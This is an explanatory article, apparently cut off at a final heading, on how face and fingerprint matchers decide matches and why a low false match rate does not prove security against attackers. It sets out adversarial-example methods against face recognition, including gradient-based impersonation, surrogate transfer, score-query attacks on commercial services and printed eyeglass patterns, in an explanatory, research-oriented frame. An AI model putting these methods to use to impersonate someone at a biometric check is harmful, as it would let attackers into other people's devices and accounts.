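# Adversarial robustness of the recognition models that control access to devices and accounts

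## How does a recognition model decide whom to let in?

Biometric recognition means recognising people automatically by their bodies or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprint, voice, iris, or way of typing or walking. People unlock phones with it, banks use it to check new customers online, and some employers use it in place of door keys. Machine-learning models, above all deep neural networks, now do most of the recognition, and developers train them on very large collections of images or recordings. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer when somebody has chosen the input to make it give a wrong one. Developers normally measure accuracy on people who are not trying to deceive the model, and researchers have shown that very accurate models can be easy to deceive.

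Face recognition is a convenient first example. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition*, a survey of work up to 2025, describes the face as the dominant biometric on smartphones, and Apple has published a fairly detailed account of how Face ID works. Fingerprint and voice systems follow the same basic steps but use different sensors.

### From the camera to a list of numbers

Apple's *Biometric security* describes what happens when the owner of an iPhone lifts it and looks at it. Once the front camera finds a face, software checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device, though some users turn this check off for accessibility. The camera unit then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them to make a depth map, and it also takes a flat infrared image. To make masks and recordings harder to pass off as a live face, it captures the images and depth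 maps in a random sequence and projects a pattern specific to that device. It then digitally signs the data and sends them to the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor where the comparison takes place.

An ordinary webcam supplies only a flat colour picture, so the software has to do more preparation before it can compare faces. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual steps. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and in its simplest form rotates and scales the picture until the eyes are in a standard position. FaceNet, a face recognition network from Google, reached 98.87% accuracy on a standard set of photo pairs with a plain crop and 99.63% with alignment, so alignment removed about two thirds of its errors.

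The system must also check that a live person is in front of the sensor. This liveness check is separate from recognition. Apple's *Facial matching security* mentions an additional neural network whose only purpose is to resist photos and masks. Not every phone has an effective liveness check. Android's *Biometrics*, a guide for phone makers, tells them to warn users who choose a weaker biometric as their default, and its sample warning reads "A photo of you may unlock your device".

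The network that does the recognising, called the matcher, turns the prepared image into an embedding, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the face. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. The lists are useful for comparing faces because developers train the network to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Google's researchers trained FaceNet on triplets, each containing two pictures of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted the network so that the embeddings of the matching pair moved closer together and the third moved further away. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, the researchers had 200 million images of 8 million people to train on.

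The network can recognize a new customer without being retrained, even if her face was not among the millions used for training. When she sets up her phone, the matcher computes embeddings from her face in several poses, and the phone stores them. Each later attempt produces a new embedding, which is compared with the stored ones. Apple explains that Face ID may add an embedding to the stored set after a successful match. It also adds one after a near miss if the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. These updates help the phone continue to recognize a user who grows a beard.

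### The score and the threshold

The comparison itself is short arithmetic. Many systems use cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow in space and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The matcher reports a match if the result exceeds a threshold that the developer set beforehand.

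Suppose an embedding has three numbers instead of several hundred. In this invented example, the stored embedding is (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3, and the threshold is 0.80. When the owner looks at her phone, the matcher produces (6, 2, 3), whose length is 7. Multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adding the products gives 12 + 2 + 6 = 20. Dividing by the two lengths gives a score of 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the phone unlocks. When a stranger tries, the matcher produces (1, −2, 2), whose length is 3. The products add up to 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 and the score is 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44, which is below the threshold, so the phone stays locked.

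(Other systems use the straight-line distance between the embeddings, where a small value means a match. If one first scales every embedding to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank all pairs in the same order.)

Real samples are messier. Suppose the owner tries again on a dark street with a scarf over her chin, and the matcher produces (6, 3, −2). The score falls to 11/21 = 0.52 and the phone rejects her. Her sister, in good light, yields (3, 6, 2) and scores 16/21 = 0.76. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.50 to admit the owner despite the scarf, but then the sister gets in too. No threshold admits the owner every time and always keeps the sister out.

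Developers measure these two mistakes as rates over many thousands of comparisons. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts when nobody is trying to deceive it. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. To lower both, the developer needs a matcher or sensor that pushes the scores of owners and strangers further apart.

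Choosing the threshold means judging which mistake is worse. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's rules for logging in to its services, notes that designers usually favour a low FMR because a rejected owner can try again or use another method. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock somebody's device at less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint reader. These are the company's own figures, and it adds that a false match with Face ID is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

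Academic papers often report a single accuracy figure instead, which is hard to compare with numbers like these. FaceNet's 99.63% means roughly one wrong answer in 270 pairs, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were false matches and how many were false non-matches. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe a more informative measure, the share of genuine pairs that a matcher accepts at a threshold chosen to give a stated FMR.

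### What a match opens

Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* explains that when an iPhone locks, the keys to the owner's most strongly protected files stay in the Secure Enclave, encrypted with a second key held by the face or fingerprint subsystem. A successful match releases the second key and the phone unlocks. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode.

The same match can approve a payment. In a shop, the user double-clicks the side button to show that she means to pay, then looks at the phone. A match can also release stored passwords, authorise sharing car keys and log the user in to other companies' apps, which receive only the result and not the face data. Android sorts biometrics into three classes by strength and ties these privileges to the class. All three may open the lock screen. Class 1, the weakest, may do nothing else. Class 2 may also answer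 requests from apps, and only Class 3 may release the cryptographic keys that apps store on the phone.

All of this happens on a device that the owner, or a thief, is holding. When someone opens a bank account from home through remote identity proofing, she photographs an identity document and then her own face, and a server typically compares the face with the portrait on the document. If the check succeeds, the bank creates an account, or opens a session on a website, for someone it has never met. The bank does not control the camera, which belongs to the applicant. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparison on the user's own device for ordinary logins, because an attack on a central server can reach many more people. If a service does compare centrally, they require it to authenticate the sensor or the device containing it before capture, and to protect the channel that carries the data.

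The phone and the bank both perform verification, or one-to-one comparison, in which the matcher tests a person's claimed identity against a single record. When a door opens to a face alone, with no card or code, nobody has claimed an identity, so the software must search the records of everyone allowed to enter. This is identification, or one-to-many comparison, and each additional record adds another chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, a stranger's chance of matching somebody among N people is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, where FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. With an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 employees, the chance is about 9.5%. Enrolling more fingers on a phone has the same effect. Apple puts the chance of a false match with Touch ID at 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and 1 in 10,000 with five.

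### Where an attacker can enter

The stranger and the sister in the example are zero-effort impostors, who present their own unaltered faces. An attacker can change the input to improve the chance of being accepted.

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a model give the answer an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the change is often so small that a person still sees the original. To attack a matcher, the attacker starts with a picture x of his own face and adjusts it step by step in whatever direction raises the score, looking for a small change δ such that the embedding of x + δ scores above the threshold against the victim's record. If he wants the system to accept him as a particular enrolled person, this is an impersonation attack, which is mostly what matters in access control. Somebody on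 a watchlist wants to avoid recognition instead, which researchers call obfuscation or evasion, although NIST uses "evasion" for both kinds of attack.

If an attacker gets in with a printed photograph of the victim, the liveness check has failed. The matcher has in a sense worked correctly, because it gave a high score to a face that really is the victim's. An adversarial example, by contrast, causes the matcher itself to make an error. Improving only one of these components therefore does little against attacks on the other.

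Attacks also differ in where the false input enters the system. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international framework for liveness checks, covers presentation attacks, which take place at the capture device, where someone shows the real sensor a photo, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and substitutes data further along, for instance by feeding a banking app a prepared video in place of the camera's picture. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposal for a further standard, links injection attacks to identity checks through mobile apps and web browsers.

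Spoofing with physical objects and adversarial perturbation overlap, although Kilany and Mahfouz list them as separate kinds of attack and put eyeglasses under spoofing. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers printed spectacle frames with a pattern that made face recognition systems identify the wearer as another person. Those frames are an adversarial example, and wearing them in front of a camera is a presentation attack. Pasting the same pattern into a video stream would be part of an injection attack.

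| Stage | What the system does | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Stores the record of the rightful user | Submit a blended picture that matches two people |
| Capture | Records a face, finger or voice | Presentation attack: show the sensor a photo, a mask or patterned glasses |
| Transfer | Carries the data from the sensor to the software | Injection attack: replace the data |
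| Liveness check | Tests whether a live person is present | Make the photo, mask or video pass as live |
| Matcher | Computes the embedding | Adversarial example: push the embedding towards the victim's |
| Score and threshold | Accepts or rejects | Zero-effort impostor: get in by chance, at a rate given by the FMR |
| Release | Hands over a key, opens a session or unlocks a door | Bypass the matcher, for example with a stolen passcode |

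How hard an adversarial example is to make depends largely on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows the whole model, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which change to the picture will raise the score fastest. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a test of the worst case. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about the model's internals, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the replies. If the replies include the score, he can see whether each change brings him closer to being accepted. He learns much less from a bare yes or no, and a phone that demands the passcode after five failures allows him very few attempts.

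The attacker can get around the limit by using a surrogate model, a different face matcher that he has a copy of. He makes the adversarial example on his own computer, where he can test it against the surrogate as often as he likes, and then tries it on the real target. This works when the example transfers, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. NIST counts transfer among the established black-box methods.

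## Why does a low false match rate not show that the system is secure?

Apple's figure for Touch ID, less than 1 in 50,000, is the chance that a random stranger's finger unlocks the phone. It is tempting to read it as the chance that a thief gets in. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) comes close to this reading when it describes the FMR as directly linked to a system's security. It cites face recognition systems with rates down to 10^−9.6, which is about 1 in 4 billion (the paper prints 40 billion). A high FMR certainly proves that a system is insecure, since a matcher that admits one stranger in twenty can be beaten without any skill. Researchers who study attacks object that a low FMR does not prove the opposite. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

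1. Testers measure the FMR with zero-effort impostors.
2. An attacker does not pick an input at random. He searches for the one most likely to get him in.
3. Inputs exist that make the system accept the wrong person, and attackers can find them.
4. Getting in is worth the effort.

So a low FMR does not show that the system keeps attackers out.

By definition, the false match rate (FMR) measures how often a system accepts impostors who present their own biometric traits. *Relations among Security Metrics for Template Protection Algorithms* (2012) expresses the FMR as an expected value over pairs of different people and describes such an impostor as a very weak adversary.

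Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how attackers behave, but few would dispute it. The same problem arises with PINs. According to Android's guidance on limiting guesses, its older minimum rules, which allow up to 110 guesses in a day, are reasonably secure if users choose their PINs uniformly at random. But users choose some PINs more often than others, and a thief who knows this tries the popular ones first.

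Premise 4 is also empirical and easy to check. Android Authority's *Google is expanding a key anti-theft feature* (2025) describes a change to Identity Check, an optional setting that protects apps from a thief who has learned the owner's PIN. After the change, any app that uses Android's standard biometric prompt will require a biometric and will not accept the PIN as a fallback. 9to5Google reports that this includes Google's password manager and third-party banking apps. When the phone is away from places the owner has marked as trusted, the setting applies and a false acceptance is now more useful to a thief than the PIN.

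The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The inputs it describes must exist in one sense, because a matcher that recognises a phone's owner will also give a high score to a good enough copy of her face. Experiments have to determine whether anyone can get such an input past a particular phone's sensor, liveness check and matcher within the attempts it allows. But as long as nobody has ruled such inputs out, a low FMR doesn't show that the system is secure. The full premise is necessary only for the stronger claim that a given system is insecure.

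### What five tries are worth

Suppose a stranger finds a phone whose fingerprint matcher has an FMR of 1 in 50,000, and the phone allows five attempts before it demands the passcode. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵ ≈ 5/50,000 = 1/10,000

A stranger can try five different fingers on a fingerprint sensor, so treating the attempts as independent is a fair approximation. His face looks much the same at every attempt, so later tries against a face matcher add less to his chance of getting in. At Apple's figure of 1 in 1 million for Face ID, five tries give him at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance.

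A low false match rate (FMR) does protect against some people. Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, give the examples of a curious office colleague and a stranger who finds a misplaced device. The protection is weaker against relatives. Google (2020) warned Android users that family members who resemble them might fool a face matcher. Two people picked at random are almost never siblings, so a matcher could confuse many siblings and still have an excellent FMR.

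A larger test does not solve the problem. A tester who sees no false match in 150,000 independent comparisons can be 95% confident that the FMR is below 1 in 50,000, and a million comparisons could support a much lower figure. But all of these comparisons would use unaltered fingers or faces. An input optimised by an attacker does not belong to the population she sampled, so her test gives no upper limit on how often such an input succeeds.

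### The average and the worst case

Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, put this in mathematical form. They call the zero-effort assumption "clearly not a rational assumption", since somebody who wants to pass as a user will present that user's data or an imitation. In slightly simplified notation, they set two quantities side by side:

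FMR = average, over all pairs of different people u and v, of P(u is accepted as v)

WAP = maximum, over all possible inputs w, of the average over v of P(w is accepted as v)

A wolf is an input that matches unusually many people's records. The definition includes artefacts and synthetic samples as well as human beings. The false match rate (FMR) is an average over people, while the wolf attack probability (WAP) is based on the single input that matches the most records, chosen from a much larger set.

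Suppose a service has 10,000 customers and an FMR of 1 in 50,000, and someone discovers a printed pattern that matches 2,000 of the customers' records. The WAP is then at least 20%, which is 10,000 times the FMR. The FMR does not change, because the pattern is not a person and was not presented in the test.

An attacker who uses a wolf, an input that falsely matches many users, knows nothing about the victim. In an impersonation attack, the attacker usually knows who the target is and can choose the best input for that person. Averaged over victims, this succeeds at least as often as using the same wolf against everyone.

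Inuma and colleagues also prove that a designer could keep the WAP below any chosen level by giving each input its own threshold, stricter for inputs that lie close to many people's records. The proof assumes that the designer knows exactly how the whole population's records are distributed around every possible input, which they concede might be difficult in the real world. The theorem still gives developers a definite target for worst-case security, which they cannot reach by lowering the FMR alone.

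*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) describes an even simpler case, in which a system reduces each sample to one number between 0 and 1. All the owner's samples fall below 0.5 and everybody else's fall above it, so a threshold of 0.5 gives no errors in testing. Yet a computer that submits numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 gets in half the time. The FMR doesn't capture this because it measures how often the system accepts a random person, not a random number.

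They then rebuilt systems for face, voice, gait and touchscreen swipes, with four kinds of classifier for each, and submitted random lists of numbers in place of the features that the software normally extracts from a sample. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the system accepted random lists more often than its ordinary error rate would suggest. One system had an average false match rate of 3% but accepted 78% of the random lists.

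This result does not carry over directly to a phone. The attacker has to bypass the sensor, as in an injection attack. Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each user, which only has to learn a boundary between that user and a sample of other people. By contrast, a matcher that compares embeddings accepts only those close to the stored one. In the three-number example of the previous section, with its threshold of 0.80, a random arrow would be accepted 10% of the time, but that share shrinks towards zero as the embedding grows to several hundred numbers. Zhao and colleagues were also able to repair most of their systems by adding suitable random noise to the training data as examples of impostors, which brought the success rate below the false match rate in 15 of the 16 combinations.

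A small accepted region stops somebody who guesses blindly. It is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who optimises his input.

### Google, NIST and the academic papers

Google acted on the argument in 2018. Mohan (2018), one of the company's security engineers, wrote in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that the usual two error rates measure accuracy well on random input samples. But neither accounts for an active attacker, so they "do not provide very useful information" about a system's resilience against attacks. He described two additional measures. The spoof acceptance rate measures how often a system accepts recordings or pictures of the rightful user, and the imposter acceptance rate measures how often it accepts people who mimic her, for instance by imitating her voice. Android began to use these rates to classify biometrics as strong or weak, with the threshold at about the level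 most fingerprint readers already met. Weak biometrics could still unlock the phone but could not approve payments. The present three classes developed from this division.

The spoof acceptance rate is closer to a worst-case measure than the FMR is. Under Android's test instructions, the tester moves a photo or mask around the phone in steps of 10 degrees, finds the position where it works best and counts the successes there. However, this search mainly covers copies of the owner's face. According to the instructions, the face test does not address LEDs or patterns that might match many people. When Android wrote the instructions, nobody had shown that these work against depth-sensing face systems, but Android considered it plausible that future research would.

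In NIST's July 2025 guidelines for federal services, Temoshok and colleagues also explain that the false match rate (FMR) cannot provide sufficient confidence by itself because it "does not account for active impersonation attacks". For this and other reasons, they allow a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, something the user has. They still set a limit for the FMR and require it to be tested with zero-effort impostors.

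In the 2020 survey already mentioned, Mayrhofer and colleagues found that most work on biometric unlocking showed only that a method could tell a small number of people apart, with no attacker in the test. They proposed ranking tests by the adversary's capabilities and effort. For gait recognition, the lowest-ranked tests use people walking normally. A study that hired professional actors to imitate 15 people of similar build ranks higher. They assume that an adversary with enough skill and resources can break any method, so a developer should report how much skill and effort the tested attacks involved.

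Academic papers on adversarial examples mention authentication mostly to motivate the research. Kilany and Mahfouz mention phone unlocking, payments and border control before discussing attack algorithms. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists biometric authentication among the critical applications where researchers can use adversarial examples to probe a model's limits. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day for tasks such as unlocking devices, logging into apps and accessing bank accounts.

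These introductions establish that something valuable is at stake, but contain less discussion of whether the attack in the paper would obtain it. Many of the attacks try to make changes too small for a person to notice, and Cao and colleagues doubt that this matters at an unattended door. The industry professionals they surveyed considered cheap, visible attacks the greater threat, which is consistent with the common objection that criminals have simpler methods.

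### What is special about authentication

Adversarial examples affect many kinds of image classifiers, but writers on biometrics give several reasons why the problem is worse when the model controls access.

Faces and fingerprints are not secret. Temoshok and colleagues point out that anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object or capture an iris with a high-resolution camera. An attacker can show the sensor a copy of the captured image, or optimise another image to match it. Some traits are less exposed. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) justifies testing with zero-effort impostors by arguing that outsiders cannot observe brain signals. That is a reasonable answer to copying, but it does not rule out attacks with a wolf, an input that falsely matches many users, because these need no sample from the victim.

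A face can be useful for authentication even though it is not secret. If a phone could always tell a live face from a copy, the owner could publish her photograph and no copy of it would unlock the phone. Security then depends on the liveness check, on the sensor data being genuine, and, against adversarial examples, on the matcher too.

People also cannot easily replace their faces. Mayrhofer and colleagues' claim that nobody can revoke a biometric needs some qualification. A person can enrol another finger, at least a few times. Template protection schemes also protect the stored record and allow a service to replace it. *Secure Biometrics* (2013) describes one family of these schemes, called cancelable biometrics, in which the service distorts the sample in a way that is hard to reverse before storing it. If a thief steals the database, the service applies a new distortion and enrols the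 customer again. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes generating a new face matching model for the affected person, without loss of accuracy.

*Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) compares several template protection schemes. It finds that the published hashing methods are all likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, and that the protection against reversal has proved fragile in some cases. Temoshok and colleagues accept that template protection can make biometrics revocable in much the same way as passwords, but note that few such products are available.

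The service can revoke the stored record but not the customer's face. An attacker who has her photograph can show it to the camera again, and the software will apply the new distortion to it. The same is probably true of many adversarial examples. The distortion must keep two pictures of the customer similar to each other, or she could not log in, so it will tend to preserve the similarity of any other input whose embedding is just as close to hers. A new model is more of an obstacle, because the attacker built his input against the old one and it may not transfer. Template protection therefore works well against a stolen database but poorly against an attack at the sensor.

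A further reason is that a company can give the same network to all its customers, so an attacker can study it on a phone he has bought himself. He can then try a wolf, an input that matches many people's templates, against one account after another, but he must make a new impersonation example for each victim. To attack phones, he also has to get hold of each device, which is unnecessary with a remote service.

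Finally, an attacker needs only one success. The owner of a photo album will hardly notice if one picture in 50,000 is mislabeled, but a single false match can let an attacker empty a bank account. The limit of five attempts hinders trial and error on the phone, but it doesn't restrict practice on a surrogate model.

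## How can an image be made to pass as another person's face?

Researchers who have a copy of a face matcher can use a general method to find inputs that it wrongly accepts. Without a copy, they have several less dependable methods. Most published results concern image files, though, which an attacker can use only in an injection attack. Getting the matcher to wrongly accept a real face in front of a camera is considerably harder.

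### The attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the matcher, written f, together with a picture x of himself and a picture t of the person he wants to pass as. He looks for a change δ to his own picture that solves this problem:

maximise s(x + δ) = cos( f(x + δ), f(t) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The score s is the cosine similarity that the system computes at login. The attacker normally cannot read the victim's stored embedding, so he uses the embedding of a photograph of the victim instead. The second line keeps every pixel value within ε of the original, so that a person looking at the altered picture still sees the attacker.

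Without that limit, the attacker could replace his picture with t and score 1, and an attacker who can submit any file may well do so. Altering his own picture is useful when something besides the matcher also has to accept it. For example, a clerk may compare the applicant with the picture, or a liveness check may reject a photo of the victim but accept the attacker's living face.

The attacker does not have to guess which pixels to change. For each pixel value he can calculate how much the score would rise if he made it slightly brighter. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇s. Software for training neural networks computes gradients anyway. A developer holds the pictures fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the network, while the attacker holds the network fixed and adjusts the picture. A common form of the step is

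δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇s(x + δ)) )

He raises each pixel value by a small amount α if raising it increases the score, and lowers it by α if lowering it increases the score. He then cuts any total change that exceeds ε back to ε, recalculates the slopes and repeats. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), the study of the patterned spectacle frames mentioned earlier, points out that this kind of procedure is guaranteed to find the best solution only for a simple class of problems. In practice it often finds one that is good enough.

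### Why tiny changes add up

A colour picture 112 pixels wide and 112 high consists of 37,632 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score responds to changes in these numbers like a weighted sum:

s(x + δ) = s(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

In this invented example, the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and the attacker may change each by two steps, which few people would notice. He raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every term adds to the score. The total gain is

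37,632 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.295

The attacker's unaltered face scores 0.05 against the victim's, below the threshold of 0.30. The altered picture scores about 0.345, so the matcher accepts it, although each changed pixel value added less than 0.00001 to the score on average. If he had changed the same values by the same amount in random directions, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the score would typically have shifted by only about 0.0015. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely makes the matcher accept the wrong person.

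(The threshold of 0.80 in the earlier three-number example would be unusually high for a real matcher. With hundreds of numbers, the embeddings of unrelated faces lie nearly at right angles and score close to 0. The three open-source matchers tested by Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, had thresholds between about 0.18 and 0.24.)

The weights in the example are a real matcher's slopes at one particular picture, and they change as the picture changes. The attacker therefore recalculates them after each step, and his total gain may be larger or smaller than the weighted sum predicts. He cannot make a white pixel any brighter, and no score can exceed 1. The example also assumes an average slope of 0.001. The actual slopes depend on how the developer trained the network. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, is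 meant to flatten them.

According to Sharif and colleagues, the first paper to report the effect conjectured that adversarial examples are inputs so improbable that even a very large training set never covers them. Later work pointed instead to the arithmetic above, in which each unit in a network adds up many inputs, so slight changes to all of them can accumulate into a large one.

The invented numbers are close to those from a real experiment. Sharif and colleagues attacked a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. They picked 20 of the celebrities at random, assigned each a random person to impersonate, and allowed changes anywhere on the face. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change per pixel of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255.

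### Attacks without a copy of the matcher

An attacker who has no copy of the target model can solve the same problem on a surrogate model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a paper on impersonating speakers, repeats an observation from face recognition that two well-trained matchers should give similar scores to the same pairs, which gives some reason for this hope. But the matchers' gradients differ, and the attacker has tuned the image using only the surrogate's.

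*StyleAT* (2026) measures transfer by dividing the success rate on other models by the success rate on the surrogate and averaging the results. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on the surrogate and 45% of the time on other models would score 0.5. In these tests, the transfer score of one attack did not fall as it took more optimisation steps, although a long optimisation might be expected to fit the picture too closely to the surrogate.

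Some published transfer rates are high. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) used an image generator to edit the face region of a photo so that the result looks natural and a matcher scores it as similar to the target. On average, 85.90% of the edited photos passed as the target on four research matchers under black-box conditions. Such rates depend heavily on the match threshold. *DiffAttack* (2026), which reports strong transfer to three of the same matchers, set each threshold at a false match rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times the rate Apple gives for Face ID.

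An attack's success also depends on the target. *FACESEC*, a testing framework from 2021, showed that knowing the target's architecture helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing its training data. Some targets are also weaker than others. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face-paint patterns that stop a matcher from recognising the wearer. In simulation, a chevron pattern that they had optimised on one network left that network's accuracy at 64.4% but cut the accuracy of FaceNet, which they had not used to design it, to 15.2%.

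If the system returns scores, the attacker can query it directly to estimate how the scores change with each pixel value. Changing one value at a time would take 37,632 queries for a single step, so practical methods change many at once. Sharif and colleagues tried this on Face++, a commercial service that they had trained to recognise ten people. It returned the three most likely matches with a confidence score for each. They kept a group of candidate eyeglass patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best found so far. When the target was not among the three matches, they first aimed for somebody who was and continued from there.

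The attack succeeded for all four pairings of attacker and target, though only with image files. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, depending on the pairing. The search began with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, so the pairing that averaged 25 queries may have involved no real search. A system that chooses among ten people is probably an easy target.

Kim and colleagues note that an earlier attack on face recognition, which used only yes-or-no answers, needed a huge number of queries. Each query depended on the last answer, and they point out that defenders have methods for detecting such a series.

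### One batch of queries

Kim and colleagues avoid the long series by generating a synthetic face instead of altering a picture of the attacker. The face has a characteristic chosen in advance, such as looking male, but the matcher accepts it as a particular woman.

The method relies on geometry. If one scales all embeddings to length 1, they become points on a sphere with several hundred dimensions. Kim and colleagues conjecture that faces which share a characteristic contain a smaller sphere within it, one that uses only k of the d dimensions. Their evidence is that mixtures of male faces' embeddings, turned back into pictures, still look male. They then prove that a randomly chosen point on the large sphere and the nearest point on the small one have an average squared cosine of k/d. With d = 512 and k = 100, the typical score is about

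√(100/512) ≈ 0.44

Many research matchers use a similarity threshold of 0.34 or less, so for most women there should be a male-looking embedding that such a matcher would accept as a match. A second network that draws faces from embeddings can turn it into a picture.

The researchers do not have a copy of the matcher, so they have it compare the target's photo with 100 reference faces and collect the scores. The scores describe where the target lies relative to the references, and the researchers use them to reconstruct roughly the same position in their own model. They call the attack non-adaptive because they choose the references beforehand and can send all 100 comparisons at once.

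The count of 100 excludes the scores of the reference faces against each other, which the method also uses. Collecting these scores takes up to 10,000 comparisons on the same service, but the attacker does this only once and can reuse the scores for every target. When Kim and colleagues left these scores out, the success rate at a strict threshold stayed below 1.5%.

With queries, the attack got Amazon's face comparison service to accept up to 93.87% of the synthetic faces at its default threshold and up to 13.70% at the stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. In a separate test on celebrity portraits, acceptance at the stricter threshold reached 41%. Transfer alone, without any queries, had a success rate between 0 and 48% at the default threshold in the main tests. Much of the attack's success therefore depends on the service returning numerical scores, which an iPhone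 does not give to apps.

The attack also needs a photo of the target, so it adds little for somebody who could submit that photo directly. It is more useful for making one person's records match a face that looks quite different. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on dating apps, where their own live faces passed verification against synthetic profile pictures. They did not take over anyone's account, but they obtained a verification badge for a profile showing a person who does not exist.

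### The steps before the matcher

An attacker may not know how a system crops and resizes its pictures. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how much this matters. They gave the attacker an exact copy of the matcher and varied only the earlier steps of face detection (seven programs) and resizing (four methods). They ran three published attacks, which aimed to avoid recognition rather than impersonate anyone, on 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities.

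When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, at least 99% of the altered pictures avoided recognition. With different detectors, the success rate fell to as little as 22%. Some detectors crop faces almost identically, and switching between those barely lowered the success rate. The resizing method also had little effect. A different crop presumably moves the altered pixels to places where the matcher responds to them differently, though the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in one comparison.

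Croft and colleagues found that the alteration itself shifted the region that the detector cropped, which weakened two of the three attacks even though the attacker had used the right detector. But attackers can prepare for unknown preprocessing by optimising one picture for several detectors and resizing methods together. In one pairing of detectors, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%.

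Impersonation is probably more sensitive to such mismatches, because the embedding has to land close to one particular record, whereas avoiding recognition only requires moving it away from the person's own record in any direction. Croft and colleagues also set their threshold at a false match rate of 5%, which makes avoiding recognition harder than at a phone's threshold but would make impersonation much easier. Their percentages therefore do not apply to a login, although the obstacle itself should still exist there.

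### From a picture file to a real face

Printing destroys the nearly invisible changes that work in an image file. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a pattern, the error averaged 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the average change of 1.7 that had been enough in the file. An attacker also cannot repaint his whole face with that precision or control how the camera turns it into pixels.

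Physical attacks therefore use a much stronger pattern on a small area. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered picture as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here p is the pattern, and the mask M is 1 where the pattern covers the face and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can choose any colours for p, but M limits them to the area covered by something a person could wear or have on the skin, such as glasses, a hat or a sticker. Some attacks project light onto the face instead.

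The pattern must work in more than one photograph, because the wearer moves his head and the light changes. The attacker therefore maximises an average:

maximise the average of s( c(x′) ) over many conditions c

Each c stands for one combination of pose, distance, lighting and camera. A pattern that does well on average will usually do worse in any one condition than a pattern made for that condition. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe averaging over conditions as standard practice, but note that flat stickers still work poorly on a face, which is curved and changes shape when the person speaks or smiles.

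### The eyeglass frames of 2016

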